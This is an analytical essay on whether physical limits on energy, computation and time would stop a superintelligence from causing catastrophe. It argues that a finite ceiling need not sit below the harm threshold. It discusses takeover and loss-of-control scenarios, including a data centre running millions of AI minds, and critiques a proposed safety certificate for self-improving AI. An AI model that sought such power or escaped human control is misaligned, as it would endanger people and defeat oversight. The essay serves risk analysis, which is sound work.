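# Why physical limits on a superintelligence might not prevent catastrophe

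## The claim that physical limits bring safety, and the objection to it

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. The mathematician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beats every human at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Toby Ord quotes the passage near the start of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of how such a process might run.

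*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) points out that a superintelligence would almost certainly have to obey the conservation of energy, whatever new physics it discovered. It would therefore need equipment to extract and transport energy, just as people do. It would also need chips to turn electricity into computation, and matter to make the chips and power plants.

A superintelligence would also need time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make progress by testing hypotheses. Smarter agents picked better hypotheses, but a test took equally long for every agent. An agent that picked perfectly finished in about 9 units of time when tests were quick, and in about 900 when each test took a hundred times longer. The set-up guarantees much of this result, because smarter agents can't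 learn more from a single test or replace a test with a calculation. Still, some waiting seems hard to avoid in the real world, where some experiments have to wait for cells to divide.

"Catastrophe" can mean mass death or destruction, permanent loss of human control, or human extinction, and these don't always occur together. An engineered pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people and leave governments standing, while a permanent loss of control need not kill anyone at first. They can also have different causes. *Extinction of the human species* lists AI-assisted warfare, AI that advances bioscience faster than anyone can govern it, and loss of control over a highly capable autonomous system, and ties the last most directly to extinction. Whether an AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe therefore depends on which kind is meant.

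### The argument and the step it skips

Some people take comfort from the fact that resources run out. Written as an argument, the thought goes like this:

1. Every physical system has finite energy, matter and time to work with.
2. So an AI's growth must stop somewhere.
3. So an AI cannot cause a catastrophe.

The argument's starting premise, that physical limits exist, is almost certainly true. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reviewed many arguments against runaway self-improvement and treated the existence of ultimate physical limits to computation as beyond dispute. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) models two limits that would eventually constrain growth, the supply of energy and the need to get rid of waste heat. The second line of the argument also holds, because growth that consumes energy and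 matter can't continue forever.

The trouble is the third line. Call the highest level of capability or influence that a given limit allows the *ceiling*, and call the lowest level of capability and resources that suffices for a given kind of catastrophe the *harm threshold*. Treat each as a single number for the moment, C for the ceiling and H for the threshold. (This is a simplification, since a system can be strong in one respect and weak in another.) The second line of the argument establishes that

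C < ∞

whereas safety requires that

C < H.

The first inequality does not imply the second. A colony of bacteria, a common example of growth that must stop, multiplies until it reaches the edge of its dish. Bacteria infecting a patient also have limits to their growth, but the patient may die well before the bacteria reach those limits.

So the argument is valid only with a further premise, that the ceiling set by physical limits lies below the threshold for causing catastrophe. The conclusion then depends on whether that premise is true, which requires estimating both the ceiling and the threshold. Each sense of catastrophe has its own threshold, so each needs a separate comparison. A system might be unable to cause extinction but still be able to cause mass death.

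It also matters which limit people have in mind, because Ord lists several at very different levels of intelligence. Even an optimal reasoner would not know everything, since it would have to run experiments, and it would still lose games stacked heavily enough against it. The energy and matter of one star could support only so much intelligence. Silicon chips and neural networks may each reach their limits far below that. Training data may lack whole areas of knowledge. A self-improving system could also stall before reaching any of these limits because of a flaw in its starting design.

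The most certain of these limits are also the highest, which weakens the safety argument. A solar system holds a finite amount of energy, but that limit doesn't protect anyone on Earth. A limit set by today's training data would be much lower, but a new method could remove it. Yampolskiy thinks we are probably very far from the upper bounds, and concludes that a process of self-improvement that does stop could still look like superintelligence to us. In *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), the researcher Anders Sandberg came close to stating the safety argument's missing premise when he remarked that a constraint has to be tighter than an energy estimate before it can reassure anyone.

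### Not infinite, not fast, not high enough

Much of the confusion here comes from running together three claims about growth. They have different evidence behind them and very different consequences.

One claim is that physical limits prevent infinite growth. A "singularity", in the strict mathematical sense, is growth that reaches infinity at a definite date. Some simple equations for self-improving AI behave this way, but *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) derives conditions under which limits on power and cooling rule it out for real machines. The result is solid, but Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models expects infinite growth, since the usual assumption is that the equations stop matching reality before that date. If they stop matching only after AI has grown by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), they will still have correctly predicted the growth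 that matters for safety.

A stronger claim is that growth will not be fast. Ord argues that each round of improvement probably has a minimum length, because training a model or building a new generation of chips can only be done so quickly. If so, and if each round multiplies capability by a constant factor, growth settles into a steady exponential. Luuk's argument about experiments also supports this claim.

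Slowness gives safety researchers time to study systems that are dangerous but not yet overwhelming, and governments time to draft rules. But it only helps if somebody uses the time, and AI that gains power slowly can end up as powerful as AI that gains it quickly. In Luuk's scheme, "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks and "slow" means months to years, and several months is not long for a legislature. Luuk also makes exceptions for purely digital attacks and for cases where someone has already built a catastrophic weapon or system protected only by a narrow authorisation check. Luuk concludes that governments should restrict what AI systems can do and know, which suggests that Luuk does not consider slowness enough.

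The remaining claim is that growth will stop before it reaches a dangerous level. This restates the missing premise, and it is the only one of the three claims that implies safety by itself.

The claim that an AI would not improve explosively is easily confused with the claim that it would be harmless. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam describes an AI whose gains shrink with each round until its intelligence has doubled overall, and he correctly says that this is not a takeoff. But the AI starts out twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it, so it levels off at about four times the team's intelligence. The example is good evidence about speed but weak evidence that the resulting AI would be harmless.

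### Who holds which view

Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, is among the best-known sceptics of a sudden intelligence explosion. He argues that the difficulty of making a mind smarter grows faster than the mind's intelligence. Stiefel and Coggan argue in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) that a superintelligence on present-day chips would need far more power than a large industrial country can generate, and that an AI takeover is therefore highly unlikely.

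The essayist Gwern Branwen replies to Naam in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that improvement doesn't have to be infinite to matter, because it will end somewhere above the human level. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than ours, and that strong superiority in only one or two respects might be decisive.

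Unlike the argument above, Stiefel and Coggan's concludes that nobody can build a superintelligence with current technology, and it does not try to show that a limited one would be harmless. They accept that superintelligence is possible in principle, so a large enough gain in efficiency would remove the support for their conclusion. By contrast, Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, finds that today's energy supply could already support far more machine thinking than humanity uses. The two results differ enormously, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much computing a mind requires.

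Probably the best case that limits bring safety rests on limits to knowledge and prediction rather than energy. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is unusually clear about what has to be shown. It concedes that a limit which arrives after AI has used up the universe comes "a bit too late for us", so it tries to place the ceiling near human level. It argues that AI learns from a stock of human knowledge that it has mostly used already. New knowledge has to come from slow experiments, since simulations only return what people put into them. The essay adds that even an AI that used all this knowledge perfectly would find the world too chaotic to predict.

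According to the economics newsletter Noahpinion, the AI researcher François Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, because once the ball is round, further polishing hardly matters. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that for many important tasks, such as forecasting elections, trained humans are already close to the best that anyone could do, because the rest is chance. If that is also true of the abilities a catastrophe would depend on (persuasion, strategy, applied biology), a superintelligence might not be much better at them than trained humans are.

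This is a serious argument, and parts of it may well be right, but it can't be right in every field. Noahpinion also reports that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for 87 years, so in mathematics, at least, the ceiling is above the level of the best humans. The Forum essay also defines its limit loosely, as our level of knowledge "give or take a magnitude", and a factor of ten above humanity would be a great deal. Its last assurance, that AI could not kill us within a day of becoming superhuman, is again a claim about speed.

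The objection is strongest when it concedes most of the sceptics' argument. Even if no machine ever reasons much better than a very able human, a data centre could run a great many copies of a machine at that level, at high speed and without rest, and the copies could share everything they learned. The argument about round balls doesn't limit the number of copies. Noahpinion, which is hopeful about AI, makes much the same point to explain how AI could transform the economy even if individual intelligence has nearly reached its limit. A catastrophe requires only enough ability, applied to enough resources, to get past whatever defences exist.

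The objection shows that the safety argument skips a step, but not that its conclusion is false. Someone who believes that a physically limited AI could be catastrophic also needs evidence that the limits are high enough to allow catastrophic harm. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Spanish conquistadors as a case of modest advantages turning into dominance, but the conquistadors were also helped by smallpox and local allies, neither of which came from thinking better.

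### One data centre

A hypothetical example is an AI confined to a single data centre that draws one gigawatt (10^9 watts) of electricity. It runs only on the chips in the building and cannot add hardware or draw more power. It can rewrite its own software. It can also exchange messages with people outside, since there would be little point in building it otherwise.

One gigawatt is less than 0.1% of US generating capacity, based on Stiefel and Coggan's figure. They put the human brain's power use at about 12 watts, so one gigawatt is also the power used by about 83 million brains. This comparison alone shows very little, because chips and brains may do very different amounts of thinking per watt.

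People in the industry worry about a similar case. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks readers to picture a "country of geniuses" with 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Amodei thinks this might be the most serious threat to national security in a century. Such a country would be finite in every respect and would fit in a data centre. However, Amodei takes the geniuses as given, and whether one gigawatt could support them still needs to be worked out.

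To judge whether the limit makes this AI safe, one would want to know:

- How much computing one gigawatt allows, and how many human minds' worth of thinking that might be.
- How the AI's growth levels off, and what a proof that it must level off excludes.
- What each kind of catastrophe takes, in skill, materials, access and time.
- How far skill can stand in for resources the AI lacks. If it can do so to a large extent, the ceiling on electricity says little about the ceiling on influence.
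- Whether the limit holds. Gwern wonders how intelligent an AI could be if it can't get out of the one computer it runs on.
- Whether a compute cap, meaning a deliberate limit on the computing power or electricity that a developer or system may use, could do better. People can choose where to set a cap, which they can't do with the laws of physics, but they also have to enforce it.

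## Working out how much computing physics allows

The first step is to estimate how much thinking one gigawatt can support. This depends on how much computing a joule can power and how much computing a mind needs. Published estimates of both differ by many orders of magnitude. Physics determines a few of the numbers, but the rest come from engineering and neuroscience, where most of the disagreement lies.

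### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer at temperature T must spend a minimum amount of energy whenever it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives this *Landauer limit* as 2.85 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. One joule is therefore enough for a little over 3 × 10^20 erasures.

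Erasing a bit releases heat because the basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one. Suppose a computer resets a bit to 0. The difference between "it was 0" and "it was 1" has to survive somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. Lloyd points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that this applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate has to release heat because it turns two input bits into one output bit, and you can't always work out the inputs from the output. A NOT gate doesn't have to, because flipping the bit again restores it.

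In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a machine can run any computation entirely in reversible steps, as long as it keeps enough information to retrace them. Such a *reversible* computer would recover the energy it used for each step, and the Landauer limit would not apply to it.

It is unclear whether anyone can build a useful reversible computer. Markov describes superconducting circuits at 4 kelvin that gave off less heat per operation than the Landauer limit, but they didn't seem to scale up. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, one of the few specialists, says that reversibility sometimes adds overheads that reduce the energy savings. He also estimates that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing. So the lack of practical reversible computers is only weak evidence that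 they are impossible. The Landauer limit does set a firm limit on the energy efficiency of machines that erase bits, which include every commercial computer.

### Limits too loose to help

Other bounds concern speed. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann derived a maximum rate of computation from the energy contained in matter and the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics. Lloyd reports that critics thought he had misread that principle, and uses a later theorem instead. A system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a distinguishably different state (ħ is Planck's reduced constant). It can therefore perform at most

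2E/πħ

operations per second. One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules by Einstein's E = mc², which gives a maximum of about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

We can compare that number with the computing rate of one human brain, which we take to be 10^15 FLOP/s. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOP/s means FLOPs per second.) This rate, a *brain-equivalent*, is very uncertain, but the uncertainty hardly matters here. Even if each FLOP took a million of Lloyd's elementary operations, his kilogram would compute more than 10^19 times as fast as all of humanity combined.

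It would also have to turn all its mass into energy. Lloyd says that its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and that removing its errors could take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun. He adds that nobody may ever reach these limits.

In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, the physicist Dan Roberts reaches a similarly remote limit by asking how many GPUs (the chips that run most AI) could be piled together before they collapsed under their own gravity. He calculates about 10^37, which would weigh as much as 150 million Suns on his figures for the size and weight of a server. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 10^4 GPUs. Roberts uses the result against people who imagine AI as an infinitely powerful god. He asks whether any power on his list of godlike abilities would be possible with 10^37 GPUs but not with 10^36, and he concludes that the limit probably doesn't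 matter if AI is merely a very transformative technology.

Markov calls most fundamental bounds on computing too loose to constrain practical computers, and that seems right. He says estimates based on such bounds implied that Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) would last another 150 or 600 years, while the industry's own planners at the time expected 10 to 20.

Markov finds that communication limits computing more tightly. Signals can't travel faster than light and processors take up space, so adding more processors helps less and less. In three-dimensional space, a calculation that takes T steps on one processor needs on the order of T^(1/4) steps however many processors share it. A job of 10^12 steps could therefore shrink to about a thousand steps at best. This limits how quickly an AI could finish a single train of thought much more than how many it could pursue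 at once.

### How much room is left above today's computers

A more useful approach is to start from present technology and ask how far each part of it could improve. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) do this in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* They measure progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software, so halving the operations a task needs counts as doubling the hardware. They call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions, but people tend to quote the totals without this warning.

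Their software estimate begins with the human brain, which they suppose uses about 10^24 FLOP to learn over a lifetime. They extrapolate that GPT-6, which was hypothetical when they wrote, would use 10^29 FLOP in training. If each of its operations were as useful as one of the brain's, it would be 100,000 times less efficient than a person.

The brain isn't the best possible learner, though. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is poor, and the brain had to fit in a skull. Davidson and his co-authors allow another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for this. That brings the total to between 9 and 17, and they take the midpoint, 13.

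The estimate for chips uses FLOP per joule as its measure of energy efficiency. A calculation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least 8 bits, rounded up to 10 to cover the intermediate steps. The Landauer limit allows 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule, and therefore 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Present chips manage about 10^13, which leaves room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, rounded to 6. The research institute Epoch AI expects only about 2 of these from the current way of making chips.

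The last estimate is for the number of chips, which is limited by the energy available to run them. In early 2025 AI used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. The estimate assumes that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by 3,000. Together, these increases would give AI about 5 orders of magnitude more energy. Capturing all the Sun's output would add roughly 9 more.

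The gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Software progress alone allows 13 orders of magnitude, and adding progress in chip technology raises the total to 19. With all three kinds of progress, the total is 24 using the energy available on Earth, or 33 using the energy of the whole Sun.

How much should anyone trust these numbers? The energy estimates are probably the soundest, since sunlight is easy to measure. The chip estimate assumes that the intermediate steps of a multiplication erase almost nothing. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier has hundreds of gates, and if each one lost about a bit, the ceiling would fall by one or two orders of magnitude. (Reversible computing could push it back up.)

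The software estimate is by far the least certain. Its range spans a factor of a hundred million, and most of it rests on a judgment about how badly brains learn. It also covers only the compute needed to train a system, and the savings in running one may be smaller. None of the totals measures how much more capable an AI with 10^24 times the effective compute would be. Still, the estimates would have to be wrong by a great many orders of magnitude for AI to be near its physical limits already.

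With its hardware fixed, the AI in the data centre has only the 13 orders of magnitude in software open to it.

### An estimate that puts superintelligence out of reach

Stiefel and Coggan reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their equation for the power a superintelligence needs is

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power of one human brain, 12 watts. The factor f is how many times less efficient computers are than brains. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, and s is the factor by which it has to surpass them. The estimate uses 8 billion for G, and 3 for s because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. With f at 2.7 × 10^13, the machine would need 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. To surpass a single brain (G = 1), it would still need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of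 the United States.

The result depends almost entirely on f, which Stiefel and Coggan derive from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so they scale this up to 2.7 gigawatts and conclude that brains are 9 × 10^8 times more efficient. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain, so they multiply by that factor to get f.

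This calculation contains a slip, because 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 2.25 × 10^8. The paper's own figures confirm this. It gives the energy for one second of simulated human thought as 7.7 × 10^13 joules, and a brain uses 12 joules in a second, so f should be about 6.4 × 10^12. The published value is about four times too high. The paper's conclusion still holds after the correction, since a machine that surpassed one person would need around 200 times the generating capacity of the United States.

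The more serious problem is that f measures what it takes to simulate a brain's biology in detail, which may have very little to do with what it takes to think. Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but insist that it has to carry out the same amount of computation. They argue that single neurons do complicated things, and that the highly simplified neurons of artificial networks won't suffice. They even consider f a lower bound, since the simulation leaves out much of what goes on inside cells. Even if some shortcut reduced the energy needed a thousandfold, the amount would still be absurd.

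They draw an analogy to a car and an ox, which need the same energy to pull a cart a given distance. The analogy seems to undermine their argument. A car pulls the cart without simulating the ox's muscles, and an engineer who estimated the car's energy use from the energy needed to run such a simulation would conclude that cars are impossible.

The Landauer limit gives a firmer reason to doubt that the brain does as much computing as its simulation. The scaled-up simulation would need about 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s to run as fast as a living brain. But a brain running on 12 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 4 × 10^21 bits per second, so the simulation would perform about a hundred arithmetic operations for every bit the brain could erase.

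In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist, says that anyone who thinks the brain needs much more than 10^22 FLOP/s has to answer this kind of argument. The physicist Jared Kaplan holds a similar view, according to Open Philanthropy's notes on a conversation with him. He finds the bound a helpful counter to the idea that matching the brain takes detailed biophysical simulation.

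The brain probably computes far less than the bound allows. Wolpert expects the method to substantially overestimate the brain's computing, because a neuron uses a lot of machinery to pass on one bit. Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020).

Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) repeat the energy estimate in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, but they say that the brain's efficiency per FLOP may remain unknown until someone defines a biological equivalent of a FLOP, which would leave f unknown as well.

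### How many minds a gigawatt could run

Stiefel and Coggan invite readers to put other values into their equation. With 10^15 FLOP/s per brain and chips that do 10^13 FLOP per joule, one brain-equivalent needs

10^15 ÷ 10^13 = 100 watts.

This makes f about 8 rather than 2.7 × 10^13. Surpassing one brain by a factor of three takes 300 watts, less than many kitchen appliances use. Surpassing all 8 billion people by the same factor takes 2.4 terawatts, twice the generating capacity of the United States. That would rule out such a machine for a long time, but it is more than twelve orders of magnitude smaller than the original answer.

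Most of the change comes from the assumption about how much computing a brain does. The simulation needs about 400 million times as many operations as the brain-equivalent used here, while the computer it ran on did roughly 1/2,000 as many operations per joule as the best current chips. The dispute is therefore mainly about neuroscience, and a good measurement of the brain's computing would help Stiefel and Coggan's critics much more than better hardware would.

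At this efficiency, a one-gigawatt data centre could perform 10^22 FLOP/s, the equivalent of ten million brains. The table gives the figures for other assumptions about the brain.

| Computing rate of one brain (FLOP/s) | Power per brain at 10^13 FLOP per joule | Brains that one gigawatt could run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1 watt | 1 billion |
| 10^15 | 100 watts | 10 million |
| 10^17 | 10 kilowatts | 100,000 |
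| 10^22 (Wolpert's threshold) | 1 gigawatt | 1 |
| 4 × 10^23 (detailed simulation) | 40 gigawatts | none |

Ten million is also a best case for the hardware, because 10^13 FLOP per joule is about the peak efficiency of a new chip using low-precision numbers. Roberts estimates that a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, an older model, draws about 10 kilowatts before cooling. Each chip does around 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so one brain-equivalent takes 1.25 kilowatts and the data centre could run 800,000 of them.

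Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. According to Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, a reply to sceptics by the AI company's researcher Dan Fu, the best training runs often reach only about 20% of the chips' peak rate, and models in use often stay below 10%. If cooling takes a fifth of the building's power, and the newest chips run at 5% of their peak while drawing full power, the data centre could run 400,000 brain-equivalents. At 20% of peak, it could run 1.6 million. Servers that answer the public also sit idle when few people use them, but an AI working on its own projects would not have to wait for customers.

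Memory may be a tighter constraint than arithmetic. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell calculates that a single GPU from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network but holds less than a thousandth of the memory it needs. Storing one such network takes about a thousand GPUs, which could run about a thousand copies of it at once. Reading the network's connections a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts. If each copy needed its own readings, one gigawatt would run only about 3,300 copies. In practice, many copies of the same network can share each reading, as companies already do when they serve many users from one model.

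The arrangement therefore favours many identical minds over a variety of different ones. A comment on the forum post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* assumes that each human-level AI would use 20 kilowatts, in which case the data centre could run 50,000 of them.

The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. By Davidson and colleagues' figures, AI used roughly 3.5 to 10 gigawatts of that in early 2025. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, that would be at most 10^23 FLOP/s, or a hundred million brain-equivalents, though the real capacity was lower because much of the hardware was older. Companies have added a great deal of capacity since, so the data centre in the example is a small part of what already exists.

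A brain-equivalent is only a computing rate. Without good software, ten million of them would do as much arithmetic as ten million brains but would not think. Better software might also do the work of a brain with far fewer operations, in which case the numbers above are too low.

### The case that the limits are near

The most sweeping argument for a nearby limit comes from Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher known for making large models run on small computers. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he complains that people discuss computing as if it were abstract, when chips have to move data through space. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for arithmetic, but the resources needed to fetch numbers grow with the square of the distance they travel. Memory already fills most of a modern chip. A manufacturer could easily add more arithmetic units, he says, but couldn't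 supply them with data fast enough to make them useful.

Dettmers thinks GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on one-off improvements, such as faster memory and calculating with 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. He expects no more of these. Steady progress takes exponentially growing resources, which better GPUs used to provide. Without better GPUs, he expects "maybe one, maybe two more years" of scaling.

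Markov supports the part about data, finding that modern chips spend more energy on communication than on computation. The prediction that improvement will stop is harder to defend. Markov notes that optics seemed to rule out chip features smaller than about 70 nanometres with the lasers then in use, until engineers used the same lasers to print features of 22 nanometres and below. (Optimists have also been wrong, as when industry planners expected processors to run at 10 gigahertz and they stalled at 3 or 4.) Fu's figures also suggest that people could get a several-fold gain from chips they already own.

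The first of Dettmers's two years is almost over, and AI has not levelled off. Models improved a great deal during 2026, including in mathematics, as the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture shows. Dettmers himself wrote in January 2026 that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text.

This doesn't refute what he says about chips, since the gains could have come from better software and bigger budgets, and his second year has yet to run. His own work suggests how far software can go. In January his team described a method for training a fairly small coding model to match the larger model it learned from on a given set of code. Generating the training data took 19 days on a single GPU. His argument is about limits on how much computing people can add in future, but the data centre in the example already has its chips.

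Cannell argues more carefully in *Brain Efficiency*. He says that a switch running at the bare Landauer limit works only half the time, that a reliable one needs up to 50 times as much energy, and that signals in a wire use energy for every nanometre they travel. He calculates that a machine with the brain's wiring and synapses would need about a watt. The brain uses about 10 watts, so it is within roughly an order of magnitude of the best that ordinary hardware could do. GPUs are one or two orders of magnitude from their own limits. If these estimates are right, engineers will have used up most of the possible gains in hardware by the time they match the brain, which leaves little for a sudden takeoff.

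*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes this on physical grounds. A machine can in principle recover most of the energy used to represent a bit reliably, so only kT ln 2 has to be wasted. Moving a bit has no minimum energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell calculates that an 8-bit multiplication needs about 6,000 electronvolts, but the laws of physics require less than a third of one electronvolt. Cannell replies that he means conventional, irreversible computers, which are the only kind anyone knows how to build, and he concedes that he should always say so. This settles most of the disagreement, because it makes his limit one of engineering. It may be a good one, but a new invention could exceed it without violating any law of physics.

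But suppose Cannell is right, and no machine will ever think on much less power than a brain. One gigawatt could then run the equivalent of up to a hundred million brains at 10 watts each, ten times more than the estimate for present chips. Even with that limit on efficiency, a data centre could do far more thinking than a brain because it can draw far more power.

Roberts's nearest limits are financial. He starts from a supercomputer that costs 100 million dollars and supposes that each new generation costs ten times as much. Companies could then afford two or three more generations, and the whole world economy could afford about five. This constrains growth, but the one-gigawatt data centre is well within these limits. Its 100,000 servers would cost 50 billion dollars at his price of about 500,000 dollars each.

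### How fast a machine could think

The same computing power could instead run fewer minds that think faster. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, estimate that AI on 2025 hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a person. They say even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, whereas transistors can switch billions of times a second, which is at least ten million times as often. Yudkowsky and Soares then allow a thousand sequential transistor operations for each neuron firing, which reduces the ratio to 10,000.

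They present this as a statement about what physics permits, and it covers only signal passing. They would be surprised if working out whether a neuron should fire took many more than a thousand steps in a row, though nobody knows how many it takes.

Cannell's analysis suggests that the speed would be hard to use. An artificial brain running at the clock rate of a modern chip would need about 10 megawatts, and if it were as compact as a real brain, it would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. He argues that the thousand ordinary GPUs that hold one brain-sized network can run a thousand copies of it at roughly human speed, but can't run one copy a thousand times faster.

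His objection is about present designs, so a different kind of chip might avoid it. Energy would still force a trade-off between the number of minds and their speed. If the data centre can do the work of ten million brains at human speed, it can run at most a thousand at 10,000 times human speed. Each of those could do about 27 years of thinking in a day, but only for the part of its work that needed nothing besides thinking.

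### Two common mistakes

People who write about physical limits often treat the efficiency of today's machines as a law of physics. Stiefel and Coggan rest their conclusion on the basic thermodynamics of computation, but their f comes from one program running on one supercomputer. With Davidson and colleagues' conversion from erasures to FLOP, a computer at the Landauer limit could run a brain-equivalent on about 33 microwatts, or an f of around 3 × 10^−6. Thermodynamics is compatible with both values of f and with any value in the nineteen orders of magnitude between them.

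The opposite mistake is to read a physical maximum as a forecast. Davidson and colleagues' figure of 33 orders of magnitude assumes that people or machines capture all the Sun's light and run near-perfect software on near-perfect chips. They note that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before that. How quickly growth approaches a ceiling and how long it takes to build the power plants and factories are separate questions. The Landauer limit would allow the data centre to run about 30 trillion brain-equivalents, but only on chips that nobody knows how to make.

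## Checking what a proof of bounded growth rules out

If Davidson and colleagues are right, software in the one-gigawatt data centre could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching a limit. Some researchers have tried to prove that self-improvement stays within limits, and others have tried to measure whether it is strong enough to become runaway growth. Their results could all be correct without showing that the AI stops below the harm threshold.

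### The growth law

Mathematical work on self-improving AI often starts from one simple equation. Let I stand for the AI's capability on some scale, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = aI^p

The number a sets the overall pace, and the exponent p measures how much a more capable AI speeds up its own improvement. When p is 0, capability rises by the same amount every year. When p is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of improvement, so capability grows exponentially, like savings at compound interest. When p is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the rate.

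With p above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time that the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The solution of the equation is

I(t) = [I(0)^(1−p) − a(p−1)t]^(−1/(p−1))

The bracket shrinks steadily as time passes. It reaches zero, and capability becomes infinite, at time

T = I(0)^(1−p) / (a(p−1))

Mathematicians call this finite-time blow-up. An AI that improves at least as fast as the equation requires will blow up by time T.

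For p = 1 the solution is I(0)e^(at), which is finite on every date but reaches any higher level H after ln(H/I(0))/a years. With p below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time, but the solution still passes every finite level eventually.

Suppose an AI's capability starts at 1 and the harm threshold for the catastrophe in question is 100. (Both numbers are arbitrary.) Suppose also that capability initially grows at a percentage rate that, if sustained, would double it every six months, so *a* is about 1.39 per year.

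| p | Kind of growth | Time to reach 100 | Time from 10 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Blows up after 0.72 years | 0.71 years | 24 days |
| 1 | Exponential | 3.32 years | 1.66 years |
| 1/2 | Quadratic | 13 years | 10 years |
| 0 | Linear | 71 years | 65 years |

Only the AI with p = 2 blows up, but all four cross the threshold.

### A certificate against infinity

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari set out to replace speculation about runaway AI with a test that the operator of a data centre could run. They begin with the building's power supply. Some of the power goes on conversion losses and cooling, and the Landauer limit determines how many bits per second the rest can erase. Multiplying by the most capability that an AI could gain per erased bit gives a maximum rate of improvement. The speeds at which data can enter the system and move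 in and out of memory give two more maxima. The lowest of the three, which they write as φ, is the one that counts. Their bound is

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ

The other factor, Φ(I), describes how much faster a more capable AI improves with the same amount of processing.

The physical limits affect only φ. A fixed power supply keeps φ from rising but doesn't restrict Φ. If Φ grew as the square of capability, the bound would permit blow-up even if power use never increased. The proof therefore needs a second assumption, roughly that Φ grows no faster than in proportion to capability (p ≤ 1). This assumption is about how well intelligence improves itself, and it doesn't follow from the physical limits.

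To check the assumption, operators would record how fast capability rises at each level and plot the rate against the level on logarithmic axes, where the slope is p. If p is at most 1 and the physical bound holds, they can rule out a singularity. The paper's summary advises them to "certify safety" in that case.

Such a certificate rules out only finite-time blow-up. If Φ(I) equals I and the power supply never changes, the AI passes the test, yet it grows exponentially and crosses the threshold after 3.32 years. All but the first AI in the table would pass the test. Jafari and his co-authors distinguish blow-up from extremely fast but never infinite growth in their introduction, but calling the result "safety" loses that distinction.

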